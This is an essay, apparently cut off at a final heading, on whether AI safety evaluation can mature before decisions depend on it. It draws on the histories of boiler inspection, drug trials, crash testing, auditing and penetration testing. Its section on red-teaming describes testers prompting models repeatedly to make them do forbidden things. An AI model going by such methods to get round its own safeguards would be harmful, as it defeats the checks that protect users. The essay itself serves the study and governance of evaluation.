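# Can AI safety evaluation mature in time? Outside testing, standards and skills in a new measurement practice

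## What AI safety evaluation is, and the argument that it cannot mature in time

AI safety evaluation is the planned testing of an AI system to find out what it can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards work. The companies that build AI test their own systems, and government institutes, non-profits, universities and commercial firms test them from outside. Testers typically want to know whether a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, or whether it would break into a computer network without being told to. The company's managers need the answers to decide whether to release the model. Regulators, customers and insurers need them too, but most cannot find out for themselves.

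Researchers have compared AI systems on standard tests since the early days of machine learning. Testing them for danger is newer, and giving outsiders access to a company's unreleased models to do this testing is newer still. It is an open question whether this practice can become trustworthy before governments and companies have to rely on it. There is a simple argument that it cannot, which depends on a few terms that people in the field often use loosely.

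### Kinds of test

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to rank systems by how many questions they answer correctly. A system's score depends partly on *elicitation*, the effort testers put into drawing out its best performance. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, describes an example from late 2023 in its post *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024). Google announced that its Gemini Ultra model had set a record on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4. The lead depended on how the testers prompted the models. GPT-4 scored higher with a simpler method, in which a model reasons through each question 32 times and the majority answer counts. Days later Microsoft published another prompting technique and narrowly beat Gemini Ultra's record.

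*Red-teaming* means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm, to find its weaknesses before someone else does. The term comes from American military war games, in which a blue team played the home side and a red team played the enemy. Computer security borrowed it for groups of people with hacking skills who attack a particular network using a real intruder's methods. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes cyber red-teaming as relatively mature and AI red-teaming as fuzzier. AI red-teamers usually receive a list of things the model must not do, then prompt it repeatedly, switching tactics, to get it to do them. At a CSET workshop in December 2024, people from universities, government and industry generally agreed that the work involves playing the adversary, but acknowledged that there were no best practices for it.

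CSET adds that people often say "red-teaming" when they mean elicitation, which has a different target. Elicitation can test whether a model understands the chemistry of explosives. For this, testers can use a copy without safeguards and should give it as much help as possible. Red-teaming tests whether the safeguards hold, so testers have to attack the version that has them. If the attack fails, they learn something about the safeguards but little about what the model knows.

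An *audit* is an independent examination of a company's claims or practices against stated criteria, and it ends in an opinion. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) distinguish two activities within an audit. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as how much computing power a company says it used in training. Evaluation, in their broad use of the word, measures or describes properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. They envisage auditors who would do both, and who would read governance records and interview staff as well as test models.

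### Who does the testing

*FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, places evaluations on a spectrum of independence from the developer. First-party evaluation is done in-house, second-party evaluation is done under contract to the developer, and third-party evaluation is done independently. The talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* applies these categories strictly. It classes the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, as a second party, along with the outside experts OpenAI recruits for red-teaming. It counts as third parties the users, journalists, researchers and well-meaning hackers who come across flaws and report them.

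Other writers use "third party" more broadly. Brundage and colleagues treat tests of unreleased models by the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as evidence of what third-party assessment can do. The broader usage is more convenient for discussing outside testing as a whole. In this sense, a third-party evaluator is any person or body that tests an AI system and is not part of the company that built it. The strict usage still captures a real distinction, because an evaluator under contract has a client.

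Third-party evaluation in the wide sense covers several kinds of work. In Stanford HAI's workshop report, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, OpenAI's representative distinguishes three kinds at that company: open-ended red-teaming through its network, assessments by specialists such as the government institutes, and independent research that the company supports. A newer arrangement is the embedded evaluator, a third-party evaluator who works within the developer and has access to internal systems, documents or staff. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, report that Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to this arrangement in September 2026, under growing public and political pressure.

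### What the results decide

The most obvious decision that rests on test results is whether to release a model. Several developers have adopted responsible scaling policies, which promise particular safeguards once a model passes particular capability thresholds, and they use evaluations to determine when a model has passed one. Apollo Research pointed out that a decision not to release could cost a company a great deal of money and that the company might challenge it in court. In 2024, Apollo thought the evidence behind the decision would not withstand such a challenge. Developers also change products in response to results that don't block release. According to Brundage and colleagues, pre-release testing by the British and American institutes found safety problems that developers then addressed.

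Governments have begun to write outside testing into law. In October 2023, according to TIME, President Biden said that companies must share independent test results with the government. Shortly afterwards he signed an executive order, which his successor has since revoked. Some American states have gone further. An Illinois law of July 2026 requires large frontier developers, the companies with the most capable models, to undergo yearly independent audits of catastrophic risk, starting in 2028. Under a California law passed in September 2026, the state will designate "independent verification organizations", though no company has to hire one. Kalkar and colleagues describe both laws.

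*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that benchmark scores now inform decisions outside the laboratory, including in marketing, procurement guidelines and public policy. Insurers also want usable figures. Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers have excluded AI harms from coverage altogether because the risks are new, possibly catastrophic and poorly understood.

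All these people want a forecast. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argues that prediction is at the core of evaluation, because calling a system fit for its purpose means predicting that it will do acceptably well on tasks nobody has given it yet. Two properties of a test affect whether its score supports such a prediction.

### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is the extent to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Burden's running example is a system that solves mazes. Suppose it solves eighty out of a hundred. Many AI systems produce partly random output, so a second run on the same mazes might yield 74 or 87, and a tester who stopped after the first run would have reported "80 per cent" with too much confidence. Reliability also suffers if the score changes with something irrelevant, such as the colour of the walls.

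Small changes in a test's format can alter a language model's score. Apollo Research cites an Anthropic post which found that trivial changes to a multiple-choice test, such as labelling the options (1) instead of (A) or adding a space, can shift accuracy by about five percentage points. It also cites 2023 work by Sclar and colleagues on open-source models, in which subtle changes to the prompt format made differences of up to 76 points.

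*Validity* is how far a measurement captures what it claims to. Suppose the maze system solves eighty mazes every time. If all the mazes are tiny, that figure is weak evidence of maze-solving ability, and the same system would score lower on a harder set. Burden proposes measuring capability instead of raw performance, for example by reporting the largest maze that the system can reliably solve. That figure should stay the same when the tester changes the mix of easy and hard mazes. It takes more work to obtain, because the tester needs a good account of what makes a maze hard.

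Good performance on a test may also fail to carry over to the world outside it. A system that masters mazes on a screen may get lost in a warehouse. Similarly, a test that works for one kind of subject may not work for another. Burden observes that a dog would score nothing on a written intelligence test, in part because it cannot read.

Precision and accuracy are often pictured with arrows in a target. A tight cluster is precise, arrows near the bull's-eye are accurate, and a tight cluster in the wrong place is precise but inaccurate. But scientists generally can't see the bull's-eye, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains. They can only compare imperfect measurements with one another, so they could miss a bias that all the measurements share.

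### How the thermometer and temperature improved together

People trying to measure heat struggled with this for about two and a half centuries. Around 1600 the physician Sanctorius used snow and a candle flame as reference points. Later candidates included the greatest heat of summer, melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and, for Newton, the heat of blood. Edmond Halley complained in 1693 that each workman kept his own standard without reference to anyone else's. These examples come from *Inventing Temperature*, NYU lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's history of the subject.

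Even boiling water was a poor fixed point at first. Granados Mateo recounts in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that when the Royal Society appointed a committee on thermometers in 1776, the best instruments still differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on where water boils. Air pressure explained part of this, and an experiment by Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher, revealed another part. He spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove dissolved air, and when he heated it, the water reached 112.2°C before it boiled, explosively. Scientists eventually solved this by holding the thermometer in steam at a specified pressure instead of in the water.

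Thermometers that agree at the fixed points can still disagree between them. Mercury, alcohol and water thermometers all agree at 0 and 100°C, but when the mercury one reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26, according to Chang's figures, reproduced in the NYU notes. To choose between them you would need to know which liquid expands evenly as temperature rises, and to find that out you would need a thermometer you already trusted. In the 1840s the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault avoided this circle by testing a weaker requirement, that thermometers of the same type must at least agree with each other if that type gives true temperatures. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350°C, one mercury thermometer read 360.5 and another, made with different glass, read 354. Air thermometers stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other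 when Regnault filled them with air at different densities. This gave physicists a reason to build on the air thermometer, though it did not prove that its readings were true.

The concept of temperature changed along with its measurement. It began as an ordering of sensations from cold to hot. Early instruments refined that ordering and corrected it, since lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has just been in hot water and warm to one that has just been in cold. A numerical scale followed, and then an absolute one, which William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) first based on the theory of heat engines and then revised. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in which each stage starts from an inherited standard and then corrects it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody could have settled what temperature is before settling how to measure it, or the other way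 round.

Weidinger and colleagues apply this lesson to AI. Evaluators want to measure things like "misinformation", which involves several questions: whether the system's statements are true, whether people would believe them, and how they would spread. Checks on a model's output can answer only the first question. The second requires experiments with users, and the third requires research on the wider systems in which people use the model. AI evaluators can also use a version of Regnault's modest test. Psychologists, who cannot observe intelligence or anxiety directly, check whether different procedures for measuring the same attribute give consistent results, and AI evaluators can do the same with two tests of hacking ability.

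### What a mature practice has

To make temperature measurement routine, people needed a good instrument, agreed standards, the skill to apply them and institutions to maintain them. A mature measurement practice has four marks: validated instruments, shared standards, trained people and independent institutions.

Validated instruments come with evidence of what they measure, under which conditions and within what limits. Wide use and professional acceptance are not enough; Kalkar and colleagues cite forensic science, where reviewers later examined the empirical support for established examination methods. Shared standards let two testers with the same question run comparable tests and report them in comparable form. Halley could not find such standards in 1693. Trained people can show, through independent testing of their own work, that they know how to design, run and interpret an evaluation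 and recognise when the evidence does not support a conclusion. Independent institutions decide who is qualified to test, check the testers' work, and keep the company under test from controlling the tester's pay.

Weidinger and colleagues reach similar conclusions from the philosophy of science. They write that a science has theories that yield testable hypotheses and instruments whose results are consistent and generalise, and that it keeps refining both. They add that evaluation needs institutions and norms. These features also depend on each other. Kalkar and colleagues stress that an evaluator may flawlessly apply a method that cannot support the claim people want to make, so certifying the evaluator's skill would not show that the claim is supported.

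Apollo Research's post describes three stages in a field's path to maturity, with aviation as the model. In a nascent field, researchers are still defining basic terms and trying out procedures, and they share few standards. Aviation was at this stage at the start of the twentieth century, when pioneers were mainly trying to get aeroplanes to fly reliably. In the maturing stage, companies, academics, auditors and policymakers agree informally on good practice, but this agreement is not yet enough to support comprehensive laws. Apollo places aviation in this stage from about 1920 to about 1950, a period that includes the US Air Commerce Act of 1926 and the founding of the International Civil Aviation Organization, which it dates to 1944. In a mature field, the standards are formal, results come with statistical confidence estimates, and the consequences of any given result are clear in advance.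 Apollo calls such a field "ready for law" and says aviation reached this stage after about 1960.

The post also lists questions that a mature field could answer. What precisely does an evaluation measure? How much of the range of possible inputs does it cover? (A test with one prompt and no rewordings covers very little.) Do the results hold under other conditions, and do reruns agree? Can the evaluator give a statistical guarantee, such as that a bad outcome is less likely than 1 in 10,000 in normal use? How well do results on present systems predict the behaviour of future ones? In January 2024, Apollo judged that evaluation was still more of an art than a science, though some branches were more mature than others. Research on fairness and bias already had voluntary documentation standards, proposed frameworks for audits and years of evaluations, while testing for dangerous capabilities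 had hardly begun.

### The argument in five premises

Set next to the speed of AI development, this picture of slow maturing gives rise to a pessimistic argument.

1. Safety decisions about advanced AI rest on measurement.
2. Measurement earns trust only when the practice behind it is mature.
3. AI evaluation is immature, because outside red-teaming of AI has little precedent.
4. Other industries took decades to mature.
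5. AI systems change within months.

Therefore, trustworthy measurement of AI will arrive after the decisions that need it.

Premise (1) is a claim about how companies and governments actually behave, and the scaling policies and the Illinois law are examples. The premise would be false if the people in charge decided on other grounds and cited the tests afterwards.

The argument's conclusion depends heavily on the meaning of "only" in premise (2). On a strict reading, a decision-maker cannot rely on an evaluation at all until all four marks are in place. A looser reading is that trust grows as the marks appear, so a half-mature practice deserves some. The argument as stated uses something close to the strict reading. The looser one supports a weaker conclusion, that *fully* trustworthy measurement will be late.

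Premise (3) combines two claims, that AI evaluation is immature and that a lack of precedent explains why. Industry and its critics largely agree on the first. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, calls the third-party ecosystem relatively nascent, with few organisations able to do rigorous and secure assessments and no technical standards that would make their results comparable. Kalkar and colleagues write that neither the criteria nor the institutions to certify AI evaluators exist at present. The second claim is historical, and one could accept that the field is immature but attribute this to something else, such as a shortage of money, too little access to the models, or a subject that is hard to measure.

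Premise (4) generalises from cases like aviation, and it bears on AI only if whatever slowed those industries will slow AI evaluation as well.

Premise (5) shortens the time between decisions, since every new model requires another choice about release. It also makes evaluations go out of date. Kalkar and colleagues point out that an evaluation of one version of a language model needs review when an updated version replaces it, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, told TIME that METR would probably become less sure of its assessments as models grew more capable. Thermometry did not have this problem, because water boiled in Regnault's laboratory much as it had in Halley's day.

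The conclusion compares *m*, the years AI evaluation still needs to mature, with *d*, the years until the decisions that depend on it. Premises (3) and (4) imply that *m* is large, because maturing takes decades and AI evaluation started late. Premise (5) implies that *d* is small, and it may also increase *m*, because evaluators have to revalidate their tests as the systems change. If *m* is greater than *d*, companies and governments will make those decisions with measurements they have no good reason to trust, and by premise (2), more of the same immature testing would not help them.

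## How other industries came to test for safety, and how long it took

Premise (4) of the pessimistic argument is that other industries took decades to mature. People spent some of that time learning how to tell a safe product from a dangerous one, and then they often needed more time to overcome opposition or get a law passed. If most of the delay was political, the precedent is weaker evidence that AI evaluators will be slow to learn their trade.

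This section covers five cases, which are steam boilers, medicines, cars, company accounts and software security. Boilers are the most informative because several countries handled the same machine in different ways and counted the explosions.

### Steam boilers

James Watt's engines used steam at only 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Watt thought higher pressures too dangerous, but his patent expired in 1800 and other engineers soon built high-pressure engines, which often exploded on steamboats. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848, according to an essay by the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson, reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). Engineers added safety valves, and lead plugs that were supposed to melt if the boiler overheated, but explosions kept increasing. Leveson argues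 that the engineers did not understand what happened inside a boiler and misjudged its operators, who could get more work done by overriding the safety devices.

After the steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis in 1830, killing about 60 people, the US Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, to research the causes. Historians consider this the first federal research grant. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes the experiments, which ran from 1831 to 1836 and included blowing up boilers in a quarry. The team showed that water in an overheated boiler did not split into hydrogen and oxygen, which ruled out a popular theory that the hydrogen then exploded. They also found that the more water they injected into hot, dry steam, the further the pressure fell, contrary to a theory that the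 water would flash into vapour and burst the boiler. Their experiments also showed that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure.

In 1838 Congress passed a law that required inspections every six months but gave inspectors no criteria. Their only income was the five dollars that the boat's owner paid for each inspection. Many inspections were perfunctory and some were fraudulent. A second law, in 1852, required inspectors to test each boiler once a year by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times the working pressure, which the law capped at 110 pounds per square inch. The government now paid the inspectors, who also licensed engineers and pilots.

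Langlois and colleagues estimated the effect of both laws from yearly figures for explosions and traffic on the western rivers. Explosions per million person-miles had already fallen about tenfold between 1825 and 1852, as boatbuilders improved their pumps, gauges and metal. The 1838 law had no detectable effect on this trend. After the 1852 law the rate dropped sharply. In 1853 it was 0.0022, when on the earlier trend it would have been 0.0095. By 1860 the gap had narrowed to 0.0022 against 0.0037, so the law seems to have brought forward some safety that would have come anyway. The series has only 36 annual figures, and it can't separate the effects of two changes in 1852, when inspectors got a defined test and stopped depending on the owner for their pay. Langlois and colleagues suggest that the government's research may have done more for safety than its regulation.

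France took a different route. Fressoz, in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, recounts that it imposed standards on boilers in 1823, when it had only about two hundred steam engines and no boiler had yet exploded there. The interior minister had heard about explosions abroad and wanted to ban high-pressure engines near homes. Industrialists objected, and the Academy of Sciences worked out a technical standard as a compromise. By 1828 an official circular specified how thick a boiler had to be:

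*t* = 0.018*d*(*n* − 1) + 3

Here *t* is the minimum thickness, *d* the diameter and *n* the maximum working pressure in atmospheres. A wider boiler, or one at higher pressure, needed thicker walls. French engineers used a safety factor of ten, while a British association later recommended five. In France, a government mining engineer also examined the outside of each boiler once a year.

Britain had thousands of boilers by 1817, when Parliament rejected a bill to regulate those on steamboats. Manufacturers argued that rules would go out of date as the technology improved, and that owners already had every reason to prevent explosions. In 1854 a group of manufacturers in Manchester founded an association that offered its members five visits a year from an engineer. The association never covered more than about 2,000 boilers. Its chief engineer left in 1859 to start a company that both inspected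 and insured boilers, and by 1865 the company covered more than 10,000. It charged 17 shillings a year for inspection and only 3 for the insurance.

In the 1860s, about 6 in every 10,000 boilers exploded each year in both France and Britain. The rate was about 2 in 10,000 for British boilers that insurers inspected. Careful owners may have been more likely to buy insurance, which would exaggerate the effect of inspection. But explosions across Britain also fell in the 1870s, while the number of boilers grew and more owners took out policies. A difference between careful and careless owners would not explain that fall.

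French rules concentrated on how the boiler was built. British insurers thought most explosions came from wear, so their engineers tracked corrosion and their premiums depended mainly on a boiler's age. France dropped its thickness rule in 1865 and gradually moved towards the British approach. The early French standard did guarantee a minimum level of safety, and an uninsured British boiler was more dangerous than the average French one. But although France had legal standards for factory boilers 79 years before Britain did, the two countries had almost the same rate of explosions by the 1880s.

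The German inspection associations arose from a similar gap in official inspections. Prussia regulated boilers in 1831 and made regular inspections compulsory in 1856. Poerschke (1911) explains in *Die Entwicklung der Gewerbeaufsicht in Deutschland* that these inspections covered only the external safety fittings, which officials could check while the boiler was running. To inspect the inside, someone had to shut the boiler down and climb in, and owners in some places formed associations to do this themselves.

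The state of Baden had no boiler inspections when a brewery boiler exploded in Mannheim in January 1865, killing the attendant. Meile der Innovationen's *Technical Supervisory Association 1866*, a local history, attributes the accident to a crack that an inspector could have found. A year later, 22 businessmen founded an inspection association, the first of the associations that became TÜV, the German organisations that now inspect cars, lifts and much else. Few boiler owners joined until 1868, when the trade ministry called on all of them to do so. The association could then afford an engineer, Carl Isambert, who found design faults and safety valves wedged shut. A year after his second tour, he reported that none of the boilers he had inspected was in acute danger of exploding.

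Isambert was reporting to the people who paid him, but national figures support his account. TÜV Rheinland's *History* gives 18 explosions among 60,000 German boilers in 1879 and 14 among 140,000 twenty years later, a fall from 3 per 10,000 to 1. Until 1881 the associations had no common rules for testing materials, and each expert decided what counted as a sound boiler. Inspection seems to have helped for about thirteen years before there were common standards. This favours the looser reading of premise (2), on which a half-mature practice deserves some trust.

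American factories had the worst record, because the 1852 law applied only to steamboats. More than 2,000 boilers exploded in the decade after the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) was founded in 1880, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*. Typical boiler pressures rose from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890. Figures compiled by Fressoz for 1882–92 show 20 explosions per 10,000 boilers in the United States, compared with 4.9 in the United Kingdom, 4.8 in France and 2.2 in Germany. Sawmills in remote forests, which ran poor machinery with little supervision, accounted for some of the higher American rate.

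*One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*, by Brennan, records that an insurer in Hartford drew up a private boiler standard in about 1888. But most states had no boiler law until after 1905, when an old backup boiler at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, shot up through three floors and the roof and killed 58 people. ASME's *Engineering History* reports that Massachusetts published boiler rules in 1908, and that ASME formed a committee in 1911 and published a national code in 1915. Seven chief inspectors founded the National Board in 1919 to set uniform qualifications for inspectors, so that states would apply the code consistently. Forty-nine of the fifty states eventually wrote parts of the code into law.

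### Medicines

A company that wants to sell a new drug first tests it in the laboratory and on animals. It then gives the drug to a small group of people to check for harm and find a dose, and next to a larger group of patients. Finally, it gives the drug to hundreds or thousands of patients and compares their results with those of patients who received a placebo or an existing treatment. Each stage limits how many people an unexpected danger can hurt. The company usually pays for the trials, and in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines the data and decides whether the drug may go on sale.

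Weidinger and colleagues trace American drug testing to campaigners such as the journalist Samuel Hopkins Adams and the government chemist Harvey Wiley, who studied suspected poisons in food by feeding them to volunteers known as the "Poison Squad". Wiley and Adams did this work in the first years of the twentieth century, and it contributed to a 1906 law that dealt mainly with adulteration and false labels. In 1937, a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about a hundred people. Its maker had dissolved the drug in a toxic solvent without testing the mixture for safety. The deaths moved Congress to pass the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 1938. Weidinger and colleagues attribute that act to the earlier campaign and say that the act created the FDA, but the agency already had its name by 1930.

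From 1938, companies had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. Congress did not require evidence that the drug worked until 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative sold widely in Europe, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The 1962 law required well-controlled studies, which researchers already knew how to run. British doctors had published a randomised trial of streptomycin, an antibiotic for tuberculosis, in 1948.

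Even a good trial can miss rare harms. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only about a 26 per cent chance of including a single case (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰). Regulators therefore collect reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of covid vaccines and myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Reports to an American database helped to reveal the link, and health authorities issued a warning and adjusted their dosing advice for males aged 12 to 17.

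### Cars

In the early decades of motoring, people mostly blamed drivers for accidents. The remedies were driving lessons, licences and laws against drunk driving. Deaths kept rising, and attention turned to the car itself. Engineers measure "crashworthiness", or how well a car protects people in a crash, by driving cars into barriers with instrumented dummies inside. Weidinger and colleagues note that European regulators later widened the idea to include pedestrians and cyclists hit by the car, so a vehicle that passed the earlier tests could fail the later ones without having changed.

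The United States passed its car safety law in 1966, after a campaign by the lawyer Ralph Nader. The law led to the agency now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which writes the standards. Manufacturers certify that their own cars comply, and the agency tests a sample and can force a recall. Outside testing in this system mostly checks the companies' own tests, and much of it happens after the cars are on sale.

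The law's effect is hard to separate from other causes. Weidinger and colleagues cite Nader's claim that safety programmes had saved more than 150,000 lives by 1985, and an official estimate of 613,501 lives saved between 1960 and 2012. The second period starts six years before the law, so the law can't account for all of those lives. Langlois and colleagues reproduce National Safety Council figures for comparison with steamboats, and the two patterns are similar. Deaths per million vehicle-miles fell by 70 per cent between the mid-1920s and 1967, mostly before the government regulated car design. Progress had nearly stopped by the sixties, with a fall of only 8 per cent between 1957 and 1967. In the next ten years the rate fell by 39 per cent. Lower speed limits after the 1973 oil crisis explain some of this, but the timing is consistent with the new standards having had an effect.

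Crash testing had long been available. General Motors was crashing cars into barriers in the 1930s, and American automotive engineers published a voluntary seat belt standard in the mid-1950s.

### Company accounts

An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts fairly present its finances under agreed accounting rules. To form that opinion, the auditor traces a sample of transactions, asks banks to confirm balances and watches staff count the stock. The audited company chooses and pays the auditor.

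American accountants had published guidance on checking balance sheets by 1917, but Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that investors had no standardised way to verify companies' claims before the securities laws of 1933 and 1934. Those laws, passed after the stock market crash of 1929, made audited accounts a condition of selling shares to the public. Auditors still often took a company's word for its inventory until 1938, when it emerged that McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, had reported large stocks of goods that did not exist. The auditors' professional body then told them to inspect inventory themselves.

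The worst failure came when auditing techniques were already well established. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from Enron. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) argue that the firm overlooked signs of fraud to keep that business. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms, and barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The United States had required audits for almost seventy years before it had an independent regulator for auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, where evaluators can have similar conflicts of interest.

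### Penetration testing

A penetration tester tries to break into a computer system with the owner's permission and reports the results. In the early 1970s the American military assigned "tiger teams" to attack its own shared computers, and they usually got in. For years such testing remained a specialised government activity. In 1988 a self-copying program, the Morris worm, disabled thousands of machines on the early internet, and the government funded a centre to coordinate the response to such incidents.

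Private customers pushed penetration testing further than legislators did. In 2004 the large payment-card companies issued a joint security standard that required yearly penetration tests of many businesses that handled card data. CREST, a British industry body, began accrediting testing companies in 2006. A financial regulator in New York made annual tests a legal duty for many banks and insurers in 2017. Meanwhile, independent researchers who found flaws without an invitation worked out conventions with software makers. Under these conventions, the researcher reports the flaw privately, the maker gets time to fix it, and then the details become public. An international standard has covered this process since 2014.

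Of the five, penetration testing is the closest precedent for AI evaluation. In both, the product is software that changes constantly, and testers need access to confidential systems. Brundage and colleagues observe that companies already share sensitive information with penetration testers under controlled terms. The field has never found a way to certify that a system is secure, so customers pay for a new test every year and after major changes.

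### How much of the delay was learning

The boiler dates in the table below come from Langlois and colleagues, Fressoz, Poerschke, Brennan and ASME. The dates for other laws are the years they were enacted. The starting points are rough. For Prussia, the table uses the year the government first acted on the danger. For American medicines, it uses Adams's 1905 exposés, although people had been selling harmful remedies long before.

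| Case | Widespread harm | First voluntary standard or inspection scheme | Legally enforced testing | Years from harm to enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers, US | 1816 | None before the law | 1852 | 36 |
| Factory boilers, France | None before the rules | None before the rules | 1823 | 0 |
| Factory boilers, Prussia | By 1831 | None before the law | 1856 | 25 |
| Factory boilers, Britain | By 1817 | 1854 | 1902 | 85 |
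| Factory boilers, US | By 1852 | About 1888 | 1908 (Massachusetts) | 56 |
| Medicines, US | By 1905 | 1905 (doctors' association) | 1938 for safety, 1962 for effectiveness | 33 and 57 |
| Cars, US | By the mid-1920s | Mid-1950s | 1966 | About 40 |
| Company accounts, US | 1929 | 1917 | 1933–34 | 4–5 |
| Penetration testing, US | 1988 | 2004 | 2017 (New York finance) | 29 |

Judging by these dates, premise (4) is broadly right about how long enforcement took. Most of the intervals are between 25 and 60 years. France is an exception because it had few boilers to regulate and could learn from explosions in other countries. The American securities laws are another, because American accountants already had a method when the crash came.

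Learning how to test took less time than making tests mandatory. The Franklin Institute overturned the main false theories about boilers in about five years, once someone paid for the experiments, but Congress didn't require a meaningful test for another sixteen years. Rules for boilers in American factories came only in 1908, although inspectors had been pressure-testing steamboat boilers since 1852. The 1962 drug law came fourteen years after the streptomycin trial, and federal car standards came about thirty years after the early barrier tests.

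Political disputes took up much of this time. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a history of the steamboat laws, lists the obstacles in Congress: opposition from boat owners, disagreement about why boilers exploded, and doubts about whether the government had the constitutional power to interfere with private property. Senator Thomas Hart Benton, who helped defeat one bill, said that he always asked whether the machinery was in good order before he boarded and had never been in an accident.

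This point is easy to exaggerate in hindsight, because we know which early method turned out to be right, while people at the time had to choose among several. The Franklin Institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and boatmen and legislators were still arguing about the causes of boiler explosions in the 1840s. A government report summarised the findings in 1849, with a print run of 10,000. If learning includes persuading the people who run the boilers, it took closer to twenty years than five. Disagreement about the causes also helped those who opposed regulation for other reasons, so better science might have shortened the political delay too.

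Measuring only the time to the first law also leaves out what each field learned later. ASME's first boiler code was a single book of 114 small pages. ASME says the 2001 edition had more than 16,000 larger pages. Drug regulators are still learning from side effects, and accountants learned from Enron that their arrangements were weak. All of these fields are still maturing, but each has long been useful.

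### Three lessons, and a warning from 1838

Weidinger and colleagues draw three lessons for AI from the history of other fields. One is to measure performance in the real world, both before and after a product goes on sale. As of December 2023, AI evaluation did little of this. Fewer than 6 per cent of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with the system, and fewer than 10 per cent considered the wider context. The history of boilers supports the lesson. French officials had a precise formula for new boilers. British insurers kept inspecting boilers as they rusted, and this approach prevailed.

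They also recommend repeatedly refining the measurements, including the definition of what is being measured. Their main example is crashworthiness. For AI, they suggest comparing test results with what happens after release. A benchmark might show that a model writes working code, while monitoring shows that users misunderstand the code and apply it wrongly. Developers could then add a test of whether people can understand it.

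Finally, these examples support investing in institutions. Wiley's experiments took years and needed a laboratory, volunteers and a budget, which a single central agency could provide. The highway safety agency measures cars regularly and has the power to act on the results. By the early 1980s, millions of defective vehicles and tyres had been recalled.

These examples are all successes, so it is hard to tell which factor mattered. The steamboat inspectors of 1838, by contrast, were a public institution with legal powers, but they made no measurable difference to explosions because they had no defined test and the owners paid their fees. Arthur Andersen had excellent tests but the wrong incentives. An institution needs both a method that works and staff who can report bad news without being penalized. Countries whose institutions had only one of these got little protection from them.

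### Drugs have a stated use and AI models do not

The most serious objection to the comparison is that testers of drugs and aircraft know which conditions of use they have to cover. The FDA approves a drug for a particular medical condition, dose and kind of patient. A trial can recruit patients of that kind and give them that dose, so its results apply fairly directly to the people who will later take the drug. An aircraft has limits on its speed, altitude and weight, and test pilots can fly it up to each limit.

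Nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose AI model, because its developer sells it for almost any use. Weidinger and colleagues consider this open-endedness a distinctive problem for AI evaluation, since it leaves testers with vague targets such as "general intelligence". They add that a person's relationship with a chatbot can develop over months in ways that a short test won't show. Fathom points out that one model may be answering customers' complaints, recommending treatments and assessing loans, and that each job has its own ways of going wrong. By contrast, an accountant examines a fixed set of books, and a toaster works much the same way from day to day.

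One could reply that older products weren't limited to fixed uses and conditions either. Doctors prescribe drugs for conditions that no regulator has approved them to treat. Boiler owners wedged safety valves shut and ran old engines in remote sawmills. Regulators coped by monitoring products after sale, licensing the people who used them and repeating inspections, and all of these methods are available for AI.

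I don't think this reply goes far enough, because an unapproved prescription is a departure from a known use.

A doctor can see when the trial evidence does not cover a particular use of a drug, but a person who gives a model a new task has no comparable boundary between tested and untested uses.

Evaluators can set some of the boundaries of a test themselves. A hospital that wants a model to summarise patients' notes can test it on that job, with its own notes and doctors, much as a drug company tests a drug for one disease. Evaluators can also test for a particular harm, such as whether any use of the model would give an amateur serious help with a biological weapon. Both questions are narrower than whether the model is safe. None of the five industries learned to answer a question that broad. The FDA does not certify a chemical as safe for every purpose, and boiler inspectors did not approve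 boilers for every pressure an owner might choose.

This changes what premise (4) adds to the argument. The long delays in enforcement came mostly from failures of will and law, which AI need not repeat. But the industries that learned to measure safety quickly had products with a known job, so their learning times are a poor guide for a product without one.

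## Whether outsiders had tested AI systems before

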